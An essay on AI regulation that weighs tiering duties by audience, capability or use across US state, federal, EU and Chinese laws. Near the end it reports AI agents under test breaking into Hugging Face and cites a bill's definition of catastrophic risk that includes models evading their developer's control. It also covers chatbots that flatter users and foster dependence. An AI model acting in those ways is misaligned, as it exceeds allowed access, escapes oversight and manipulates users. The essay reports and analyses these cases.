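# Should AI rules depend on how vulnerable the audience is?

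## What it means to tier AI by audience, capability or use

Laws on artificial intelligence require companies that build AI systems or offer them to the public to take steps such as testing a system before release, telling users that they are talking to a machine, and keeping certain material away from children. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects from deepfakes to hiring software, but anyone who drafts one has to decide what should make a company's duties heavier. One option is to base those duties on who uses the product, as many state chatbot laws now do for children.

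Four people might open the same general-purpose assistant, a chatbot that its provider offers to the public for many tasks. A programmer wants help with a fault in some code. A 13-year-old asks for help with homework, then starts talking about a falling-out at school. An 80-year-old man with memory loss asks how many of his heart tablets to take, having forgotten that he asked an hour ago. A woman in a suicidal crisis writes that she can't see the point of going on. Their accounts may well look much alike to the provider.

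If the provider's duties are set for the programmer, they will be light and the other three will have little protection. If they are set for the 13-year-old, the programmer must either prove his age or use a children's product. Rules written for children may also do nothing for the man and the woman, because both are adults. The man needs protection from a wrong dose, while the woman needs protection from a conversation that goes along with her despair.

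### Four ways to assign duties

A tier is a legal category that determines how strict a provider's duties are. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans practices at the top level and adds no new duties for systems at the bottom. A legislature that wants tiers must decide what places a product in one. There are three main criteria it could use, and an alternative approach that doesn't use tiers.

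An *audience-based tier* depends on who uses the product or is likely to. Under California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must assess the risks to them, submit to independent audits and offer parental controls, whereas a company that identifies and shuts out minors need only check ages and publish how it does so, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. (A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over many sessions.)

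A *capability-based tier* depends on what a model can do, which regulators often measure indirectly by the computing power used to train it. The AI Act takes this approach in a separate chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) says the Act regulates these models "according to their capabilities".

A *use-based tier* depends on the purpose the provider intends for a system. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs falls into the AI Act's high-risk level because of what employers do with it, even if the software is simple.

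A *conduct rule* is a ban or duty that applies to a practice, whoever the user is. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions for the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation: someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system; the system uses subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques; the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour; and they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. None of these conditions mentions age or health.

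These approaches give quite different results for the evening's assistant. A capability-based tier gives the provider identical duties towards all four people, because they are all talking to the same model. A use-based tier is hard to apply to the product at all, because an assistant for everything has no single intended purpose. Under an audience-based tier, the provider's duties depend on whether the 13-year-old is, or is likely to be, among the users. A conduct rule applies to all four conversations, and compliance depends only on what the assistant did in them.

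In practice, legislatures mix the approaches. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) listed both SB 53, on large developers of AI models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, among that year's bills. The AI Act combines use-based tiers, capability-based tiers and conduct rules. The dispute is therefore usually about whether a given duty, such as an audit or a limit on flattery, should depend on the audience, rather than about which single approach a country should adopt.

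### Three senses of vulnerability

The case for audience-based tiers rests on vulnerability, meaning that some people are more likely than others to be harmed by the same product. Lawyers often use the word without defining it. *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a blog post from Oxford University Press, counts 68 definitions in the Act but none for vulnerability, although the Act refers to it repeatedly. The legal blog Transformative Private Law criticizes the word as a "loose umbrella term" that gives enforcers little guidance. That criticism seems right. The word covers a lasting trait, a passing state and a relation of dependence, which is a practical problem because a law needs a different trigger (the fact that creates a duty) for each.

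Age is the standard example of a lasting trait, and a provider can check it once, when a user opens an account. California's Digital Age Assurance Act has operating systems collect a user's age at set-up and pass one of four brackets to apps: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. This would identify the 13-year-old but put the man of 80 in the same bracket as the programmer. *GrandGuard* (2026) sets out 50 types of chatbot risk specific to older users, based on 25 documented cases, 1,000 posts from an online forum on elder care and six earlier studies. Financial exploitation through chatbots and medical emergencies after AI health advice recur in the documented cases. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes that regulators replace the yes-or-no age gate with classes of developmental risk, and treat AI products aimed at older or impaired people as high-risk by default. This may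 not help the man with the heart tablets, because nobody aimed the assistant at him. His difficulty is memory loss, which many people of 80 do not have.

The woman's crisis is a passing state that no check at sign-up could have found, so a rule to protect her has to be triggered by something that happens in the conversation. California already has such a rule. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1119* (2026), SB 243 requires companies to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and to refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. These duties apply whatever the user's age, whereas the statute's extra duties towards minors began only when the company knew that the user was a minor.

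This kind of trigger depends on the user giving some sign of their state, and many states produce none. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) points out that fatigue, grief, illness, stress or money trouble can reduce a person's ability to judge an attempt at influence. The programmer might be tired and in debt that evening without mentioning it. The line between states and traits is also blurry. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, distinguish *inherent* vulnerability, which comes from having a body and needing other people, from *situational* vulnerability, which comes from circumstances and can be short-term, intermittent or enduring. Their example is a family whose home has flooded. The family is vulnerable for some weeks if it has insurance and government help, but perhaps permanently if it lives in a poor country and has neither.

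The idea that vulnerability is a relation goes back to the philosopher Robert Goodin, whose account Rogers and colleagues discuss at length. Goodin holds that a person is always vulnerable to a particular agent with respect to a particular threat, and that the agent's responsibility grows with its power to affect the person's interests. A claimant waiting on a benefits office is a clear example. The AI Act uses this idea when it lets the European Commission weigh imbalances of power before extending the list of high-risk uses. The organisation's position is the trigger, so nobody needs to know anything about the claimant, who may be a healthy adult of 35.

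A chatbot can itself create dependence over weeks of use, so a rule about that dependence has to address the chatbot's design. Adam's Law partly does this for children. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a company is liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against emotionally manipulative outputs that foster reliance and promote isolation from friends and family. Rogers and colleagues' third category, *pathogenic* vulnerability, covers vulnerability produced by abusive or unjust relationships. They add that a policy meant to protect people can produce it too.

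A further distinction cuts across all of this. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, separate exploiting a vulnerability from merely having an impact on it. An advertising system that detects a user's money trouble and then bombards that user with high-interest loan offers exploits it. A health service recommender that suggests expensive treatments, with no information about what the user can afford, may do the same person as much damage without exploiting anything. A ban on exploitation reaches the loan advertiser. To reach the recommender, a law would probably need a duty to look for such effects in advance, and that is the sort of duty that tiers distribute. (Galli and Novelli also hold that every user of AI is vulnerable to some degree, which, if true, makes the whole business of picking out groups look rather different.)

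### Susceptibility, exposure and severity

Arguments about vulnerable users tend to conflate three quantities that can vary independently. *Susceptibility* is how likely a given output is to harm a particular user. *Exposure* is how much of that output the user encounters. *Severity* is how bad the harm is if it occurs. The expected harm to a group is roughly the product of these three quantities and the group's size.

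Evidence that a group is much more susceptible to harm does not establish that it suffers most of the harm, or vice versa. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 users in every 100 are four times as susceptible as the rest, and that exposure and severity are the same for everyone. Those five then suffer about 17 percent of the harm. If they also spend three times as long with the product, their share rises to about 39 percent.

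Exposure depends heavily on how a company builds its product. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI put companion apps and general-purpose assistants through the same simulated suicidal crises. The companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per trial and the general-purpose models 5.0. Since the crises were the same, the threefold gap comes from the products. The study counted warning signs in simulated conversations, not injuries, and a language model graded the replies against a rubric that experts had reviewed. Still, a law based only on who the user was would have treated both types of product alike.

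Severity causes more confusion because scholars often include susceptibility in it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that a chatbot which reinforces delusions poses a qualitatively different risk to someone who already has psychosis, and that existing scales for grading AI incidents don't adjust for who the victim was. It proposes adjusting severity for vulnerability. Galli and Novelli call vulnerability a "risk amplifier" and connect it to both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Combining these concepts may be harmless when grading an incident afterwards, but it causes problems when writing duties because the remedies differ. High susceptibility is a reason to give that user different answers, while high exposure is a reason to set time limits or change the features that keep people talking. Great severity can justify a duty towards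 everyone, even where the harm is rare.

### Why a mixed audience is harder for AI

Regulators have long sorted products such as films and toys by audience. A film is finished before anyone rates it, so the examiners see what the audience will see, and the rating holds for every showing. A toy maker chooses an age range, designs the toy for it and prints it on the box, and the toy stays the same even if a younger child plays with it.

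The same assistant produces different text depending on who is using it and what they type, so a 13-year-old and a programmer will see different things. An examiner can sample conversations but cannot read those that haven't happened yet, and the riskiest conversations may be the longest and most personal. The audience can also change, since families share tablets and a user who was well on Monday may be in crisis on Thursday.

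A legislature also cannot easily avoid the problem by regulating only the products that look dangerous. California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether a system is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets as companions. The case behind Adam's Law suggests why the state's legislators wanted that breadth. They named the law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 after what their press release calls "coaching by ChatGPT", a general-purpose assistant.

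Lawmakers writing rules for a mixed audience must decide how to treat users whose age the provider does not know. Under a *knowledge standard*, protections apply only once the provider knows, or should know, that the user belongs to the protected group. Many state chatbot laws use this standard, and SB 243 used it for its duties to minors until Adam's Law deleted those provisions (official digest, reproduced in CalMatters 2026). Adam's Law replaced them with a *protective default*, under which companies must, from July 2027, either determine each user's age or give everyone the minors' protections.

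No single default is safe for all four people. A protective default is the cautious choice for the 13-year-old, but its protections include switching off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and restricting its notifications. A man who cannot remember whether he has taken his tablets might want both features, and he would have to prove he is an adult to get them.

### What the two sides disagree about

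*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes two policies that governments and companies have tried with human-like AI. One restricts certain kinds of interaction for everyone, on the grounds that they are too risky or too hard to keep within limits. The other identifies the groups most at risk and protects them, leaving other adults unrestricted. People who agree entirely about the ethics of protecting a child can still disagree about which policy to choose, because the choice depends on four questions that are all at least partly factual.

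1. Where does the harm fall? Group protection makes most sense if harm is concentrated in the groups that a law would name, and much less if most of it lands on ordinary adults.
2. Can a provider tell who is vulnerable? Age is the easiest case, and the woman in crisis and the man with memory loss are both harder.
3. Do restrictions by audience change what people actually encounter, or do users get round them?
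4. What do the restrictions cost, both to the adults who must prove their age or accept a reduced product and to the protected people who lose something useful?

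## The case for tiering by audience, and the laws that do it

The case for tiering AI rules by audience is that the same conversation is likely to do a child more harm than an adult, that a child is less able to recognize the danger or refuse it, and that the company running the chatbot can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else can. Someone can accept this argument without believing that chatbots are safe for adults. Legislators and child-safety groups have made it in bills, committee papers and campaign sheets, and since 2025 it has led to a series of statutes, nearly all of them about children.

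### The argument

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it missed them. A programmer will probably read this as a figure of speech, but a lonely ten-year-old may believe it. New York's chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, regulates some outputs according to their effect on the more trusting reader. Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines an output as "deceptive as to minors" if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. California's Adam's Law similarly uses the standard of "a reasonable child" for severe psychological harm, whereas American law more often uses that of a reasonable person.

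Much of the feared harm builds up over time. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message is alarming, but over months the messages may lead the child to rely on the chatbot instead of people, and a child who has had few friendships has little to compare it with.

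Nobody knows how common this is, as some legislators admit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, describes companion chatbots as tools that "simulate human connection". In its analysis of a sister bill, the committee wrote that the full effects of turning to AI in place of human connection are unknown, especially for children. But it pointed to studies suggesting that the products are addictive, and to several incidents in which users harmed themselves or died by suicide. This is a precautionary argument for acting before long-term studies are finished, since today's children will have grown up by then.

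Adults may consent to risks they understand, but the law already treats children as less able to understand them. Eurochild (2026), a children's rights network, cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives children special protection because they "may be less aware of the risks, consequences and safeguards concerned". The regulation also requires a parent's consent before an online service processes the data of a child below a certain age, which each country sets between 13 and 16. If a child below that age can't consent to a company processing her data, it is hard to see why she should be able to consent to the company simulating a friendship with her.

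Somebody else then has to prevent the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the costs of accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at least expense. Parents can't supervise AI use they don't know about, and many don't know what their children are doing. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 percent said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26 percent. Among the users in that age group, 14 percent turned to it to confide. Only 32 percent of parents felt well enough supported to guide their children's use. These are self-reports from one country, and some of the children may have exaggerated.

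The company decides whether the chatbot remembers, how it talks and when it sends a notification, and can test all of this before release. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen draws the conclusion: "Our KIDS Act is reversing the burden of proof" (quoted in LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*).

None of this yet shows that duties should differ by audience, since a company that can cheaply prevent harm could do so for everyone. But many safeguards also take something away from users. Suppose, for illustration, that a daily time limit prevents 100 serious harms per million children and 10 per million adults, and annoys both groups equally. If legislators would accept that much annoyance to prevent 50 serious harms but not to prevent 10, they should impose the limit only on children. Tiering is therefore justified only if the groups differ enough in harm and if telling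 them apart is less of a burden than the annoyance it saves.

### California: from knowing to finding out

The California Legislature first regulated companion chatbots with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Newsom approved on October 13, 2025. Under SB 243, a company has two duties to all users. It must have the crisis protocol, and it must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. The statute originally added three duties for a company that knew a user was a minor, which Eichen and Leong list as telling the user that they were talking to AI, reminding them every three hours to take a break, and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

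A company that never asked users their age would rarely have had to do any of the three. California had begun to close this gap with the age signals in its Digital Age Assurance Act. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a developer that receives a signal counts as knowing the user's age range "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal".

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same month. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm. In his veto message, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent", but wrote that the state could not prepare young people for a future full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". He promised to work on a bill that built on SB 243. SB 1119, Adam's Law, came the following year.

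To determine a user's age under SB 1119, a company must first rely on the signal from the device or app store. If that doesn't settle the matter, as may happen in a web browser, the company must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. According to Eichen and Leong, draft regulations from the state's Attorney General would accept facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor and reveal nothing else. The draft rejects a user's own word. (How often such checks get the age wrong is a separate matter.)

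A company that skips these checks must give everyone the child's version. That version turns off memory and notifications, and by default it limits a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with an account linked to the child's can change these settings. Users aged 16 and 17 may reopen old conversations, provided the company doesn't use those conversations to build lasting profiles.

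The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of output. Some are obvious, such as sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. Others are close to what companion apps ordinarily do: simulating romantic interest, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, flattering the child out of proportion to the context, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often.

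Before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, the company must also assess the risks to children in writing and document what it did about them. An outside auditor must check compliance by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's first public release if that is later, and every two years after that. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue for breach of the main safeguards, but emotional harm must involve serious distress and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

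The audit rule has a large gap, because it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual gross revenue until 2032. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the American Innovators Network had argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The exemption partly addresses that complaint, but it probably also covers many makers of dedicated companion apps, the kind of product that did worst in the simulated crises run by researchers in Singapore and at FAR.AI.

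The option to exclude children may matter more in the long run. A company that excludes them doesn't need the assessment, the audit or the child's version, so every duty legislators add to the child's tier makes exclusion more attractive. If enough companies exclude children, California will end up close to the outcome Newsom vetoed AB 1064 to avoid.

### New York and Connecticut

New York's statute names twelve "unsafe AI companion features" and forbids companies to provide them, except to users the company has found to be adults. It requires no audits or risk assessments. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, and the campaign group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet on an earlier draft, listed features that simulate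 companionship first among those to keep from minors.

The twelve features cover outputs that

- suggest the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions;
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- present the chatbot's "personal opinions" or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- raise the user's emotions unprompted;
- draw on personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
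- deceive minors about the system's mechanical nature;
- simulate companionship in some further way that the Attorney General identifies by regulation;
- promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse;
- encourage secrecy or isolation, or discourage the user from seeking help;
- put engagement ahead of the system's safety guardrails; or
- contain sexually explicit material.

The law covers almost any generative system that holds a conversation, including general-purpose assistants. Customer service bots and technical tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $25,000 per violation, and the Attorney General can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called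 it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

The law is strong but vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the same outlet that it leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If the 13-year-old with her homework asks which of two paragraphs is better and the assistant replies "I think the second one", a strict reader could call that a personal opinion. An attorney general seems unlikely to sue over it, but a company's lawyers have to plan for the text as written.

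The memory rule raises a more serious problem. Roeingh gives the case of a child who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day. A system that no longer has the first conversation could lack vital context. California makes an exception by excluding information necessary for the child's safety from its definition of memory, and the European proposal also has a safety exception. New York's twelve-hour rule covers information about a user's mental health, but its text contains no such exception.

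Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 forbids companies to offer minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. They found Connecticut's list of interactions broader than other states' lists. It includes offering mental health services, outside tightly defined exceptions.

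Connecticut's rule differs greatly in practice from a "reasonable measures" rule. A company whose filters stop all but one harmful reply in 100,000 could defend itself in most states by pointing to the filters. In Connecticut, that one reply would be some evidence that the bot is capable of the harm, and the company would have to argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Since language models can produce almost any text, a strict court could read the rule as barring minors from most general-purpose assistants. AB 1064 had a similar test.

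Rules proposed in Colorado in August 2026 show how the milder standard might work. The Attorney General's office would consider how effective the available safeguards are, and how well the company tested and monitored its product, fixed problems and kept records. A careful company could comply with this standard, but it would also allow some failures.

### Rival bills in Congress

The federal bills divide along much the same line, between keeping children away from AI companions and making companions safer for them. As introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, the GUARD Act (S. 3062) would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. A finding in the pending bill calls protecting children from human-like chatbots "a compelling governmental interest". The phrase comes from the test that American courts apply to many limits on speech, so the drafters evidently expected a free-speech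 challenge. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in May that the Senate Judiciary Committee had advanced a bill restricting children's access to chatbots. The printed text of S. 3062 shows that the committee struck out the original definitions when it sent that bill on.

The SAFE KIDS Act is much closer to Adam's Law. It was introduced on June 23, 2026 as the *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (2026), and would require parental settings and independent audits and ban both advertising targeted at children and the sale of their data. The Office of Senator Curtis' *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026) adds that companies would have to assess and reduce risks to children before launch, before major updates and once a year. The stated reasons for the bill are harmful content, unhealthy emotional dependence and the collection of sensitive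 information.

Two more Senate bills have narrower targets. The CHATBOT Act would require vendors to build parental controls. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee has yet to schedule action on it. The Youth AI Privacy Act focuses on data and design. Its findings cite Congress's responsibility to protect minors from harm related to human-like design, prolonged engagement, deceptive advertising and invasive privacy practices.

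None of the four had become law by late October 2026, when the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. The states' statutes are therefore the American law in force on the subject.

### The European proposal and China's measures

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. Its stated aims are to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems and to replace differing national rules with one age limit (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

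Its age bands apply to social media but not to chatbots. Children under 13 could not hold social media accounts. Children aged 13 and 14 could have limited accounts under a parent's supervision, with an hour of screen time a day, and from 15 they could open their own. Galissaire explains that Article 14 would let children under 13 use chatbots and companions if a parent enables and controls the access through parental tools.

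The rest of Article 14 concerns design. Companies whose chatbots are accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default they could not reuse a minor's earlier conversations, except for safety, and they would have to assess risks before release. A chatbot inside a game or a social network could not switch itself on or be displayed prominently. Roeingh notes that the same duties apply to dedicated companions and to general conversational chatbots, so a company could not avoid them by relabelling its product. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

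LaCasse reports fines of up to 6 percent of global annual revenue, independent audits of new products and investigations that must finish within 90 days. He says the requirements apply only to "very large online platforms", a category in existing EU law. Article 14 seems to apply more widely. Roeingh mentions that it exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring risks after release, which would be pointless if only the largest platforms had duties.

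Galissaire asks why the Commission would ban an 11-year-old from holding a social media account but let the same child talk to an AI companion with a parent's permission. In the French survey, 16 percent of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used companions, although most companions' terms restrict access under 13. One possible defence is that by then the companion would have its memory off and its simulated affection restrained. That defence works only if companies and regulators can tell attachment from dependence, and Roeingh doubts that they can. A child may confide in a chatbot for months without harm, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

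China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, forbid providers to offer minors virtual partners or relatives and require a minor mode. China bans the role itself, whereas California requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent certain outputs, including simulated romance. The Chinese rule is probably simpler to enforce, because an inspector can find a virtual mother or boyfriend more easily than excessive flattery, but it does less about an assistant that becomes a confidant without having an official role.

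### What happens when nobody knows the user's age

Most of these laws aim to protect children from the same things. They differ more in what they require of a company when it doesn't know a user's age, which may be the case for most users of a general-purpose assistant.

| Trigger | Where it applies | What a user of unknown age gets | The typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge standard | Most state chatbot laws; SB 243's former duties to minors | The adult version | A child gets the adult version |
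| Duty to determine age | Colorado; Georgia, for some products | The version that the age estimate points to | Mistakes in both directions |
| Protective default | Adam's Law; New York | The child's version | An adult gets the child's version |

Under a knowledge standard, the 13-year-old who opened her account without giving an age gets the adult version. The weaker form of the standard applies only if the company actually knows her age, so the company can avoid the duties by keeping no record of it. Tobey and colleagues found that most of the twelve state laws use a stronger form, which also applies when the company has reason to know. A girl who asks for help with eighth-grade algebra and then describes a quarrel at school has given it some reason. Even then, she is protected only after she reveals something, and a guarded child may reveal very little.

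If companies must determine users' ages, they no longer benefit from not knowing them. Colorado requires companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate age. Georgia does too, but only where this is proportionate to the risk that the user will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. That limit makes sense if sexual material is the main worry, but it doesn't help a child who is dependent on an AI companion that never produces any.

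One clause in New York's law makes the child's version the default for every user. A company may provide the barred features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the company has used an approved method to determine that. The law defines a covered minor as a user whom the company actually knows to be a minor, which resembles the old knowledge standard, but a company that has checked no one's age must still give all its users the child's version. Until the state's regulations are in effect, the company may accept a user's claim to be under 18 but not a claim to be an adult. It must also offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either doesn't require government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the company.

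A protective default is the best of the three for the 13-year-old, and it also gives the company a commercial reason to find out which users are adults. But it restricts the programmer too. If he won't go through an age check in New York, his assistant isn't allowed to flatter him, offer him opinions or remember personal matters he mentioned the day before. Under California's slightly different version, a company that skips age checks must apply the time limits to him until it actually knows he is an adult.

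The three triggers may give the same result when the age check is wrong. Suppose the girl uses her mother's tablet and the device sends a signal of 18 or over. She then gets the adult version under all three, unless the company has chosen to give everyone the child's version or has another reason to doubt the signal. A protective default covers users whose age is unknown, so it may not protect a child who is misidentified as an adult.

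### Crisis and old age

Ten of the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues compared had heavier duties towards minors. Rhode Island and New York did not, though New York has since added them. All twelve require a protocol that detects expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to help, and most forbid companies to offer a chatbot without one. Almost all of these states therefore handle crises through a duty that covers every user and takes effect when signs of crisis appear in the conversation.

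This suits the woman who writes that she can't see the point of going on, but the protocol often requires little. In California, the main requirement for adult users is a referral to a hotline or text line. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon further requires companies to use clinical best practices in deciding what the chatbot does if someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after the referral.

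Adam's Law requires companies to do more for a child in the same condition. If a company concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line through the app or device. Notifying a parent clearly belongs in a child's tier. But a direct connection would help a 30-year-old woman just as much, and the argument about children's trust or consent doesn't justify making her copy out the number. She would get the connection only if the company chose to give everyone the child's version.

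Older people hardly appear in these laws. Tobey and colleagues record no special duty towards them in any of the twelve states. The argument for protecting children partly applies to the man with memory loss. He too may misjudge what a chatbot tells him, and his provider may also be best able to prevent a mistake. But a child of 13 lacks full legal capacity and normally has a parent who can consent for her, while a man of 80 keeps the right to make his own decisions unless a court finds otherwise. Imposing the children's version of a chatbot on everyone over 75 would insult most of them and miss a man of 60 with early dementia.

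General law does protect adults. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection statutes, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, ABC News reported. But such suits come after the harm and don't require a company to think about older users before it releases a product.

China's Interim Measures are the exception. They require guidance and warnings for older users, which leaves the choice with the user. An earlier draft, though, would have barred services from simulating an older person's relatives. When a user's life is at risk, the provider must contact a guardian or an emergency contact. For the man who keeps asking about his heart tablets, that could mean a call to his daughter. California's crisis protocol would probably not apply to him, because he might take a second dose by mistake but has expressed no wish to harm himself.

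## The case for tiering by capability

Laws on children's chatbots protect the user, but some of the worst harm an AI model could do would be to other people. The programmer asking about a fault in his code is a healthy adult, so tiering by audience puts him in the lightest category. Yet of the assistant's four users, he is probably the best able to use it to break into a hospital's computers. If the hospital then has to cancel operations, the patients who suffer may never have used a chatbot. Supporters of capability-based tiers want the heaviest duties to depend on what a model can do, because that largely determines whether such an attack would succeed.

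### Harm to people who never used the product

The July 2026 text of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out the harms in question. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

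- given help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it; or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

None of this depends on the user's age or health. A released pathogen would kill children whether or not they used the chatbot, so checking users' ages would not protect them. A company might still want to know who its users are, for example to reserve help with virology for vetted laboratories. But it would be trying to stop people who might be dangerous, rather than the 13-year-old or the man with memory loss.

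In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had no customers, so a law based on audience would not have applied to them. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Houchin, who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act that week, described an advanced system "reaching systems it was never supposed to touch". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says Washington had begun to take such risks more seriously in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's "unprecedented cyber capabilities".

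Capability-based duties begin before release, and sometimes before a company's own staff may use the model, because an attacker needs dangerous help only once. A company can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) after publishing them, because anyone can copy and run them. The risk assessment in Adam's Law also comes before release, but only for chatbots open to children. A model that a company uses only internally, to write code or do research, has no public audience.

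A capability-based tier is also hard to escape by relabelling the product. To escape a tier based on audience, the owner of a companion app can shut minors out or try to pass the app off as a productivity tool, but renaming a model doesn't change how much computing went into it. California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also counts any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

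People who accept this argument can also support chatbot laws for children. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders in September 2026 for binding, government-set safety standards for advanced AI. The signatories included Common Sense Media, a backer of New York's chatbot law. The letter mentions "additional child chatbot safety requirements" as a separate matter that deserves Congress's attention. But the two causes compete for legislators' time. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senator Ted Cruz cancelled a committee session on frontier AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

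### The European and state thresholds

The main laws on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, set thresholds by the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. The EU has two thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that took more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and can generate language, images or video ordinarily counts as general-purpose. Its provider then has fairly light duties, such as complying with copyright law. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce the risks. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or expecting to meet it.

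A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

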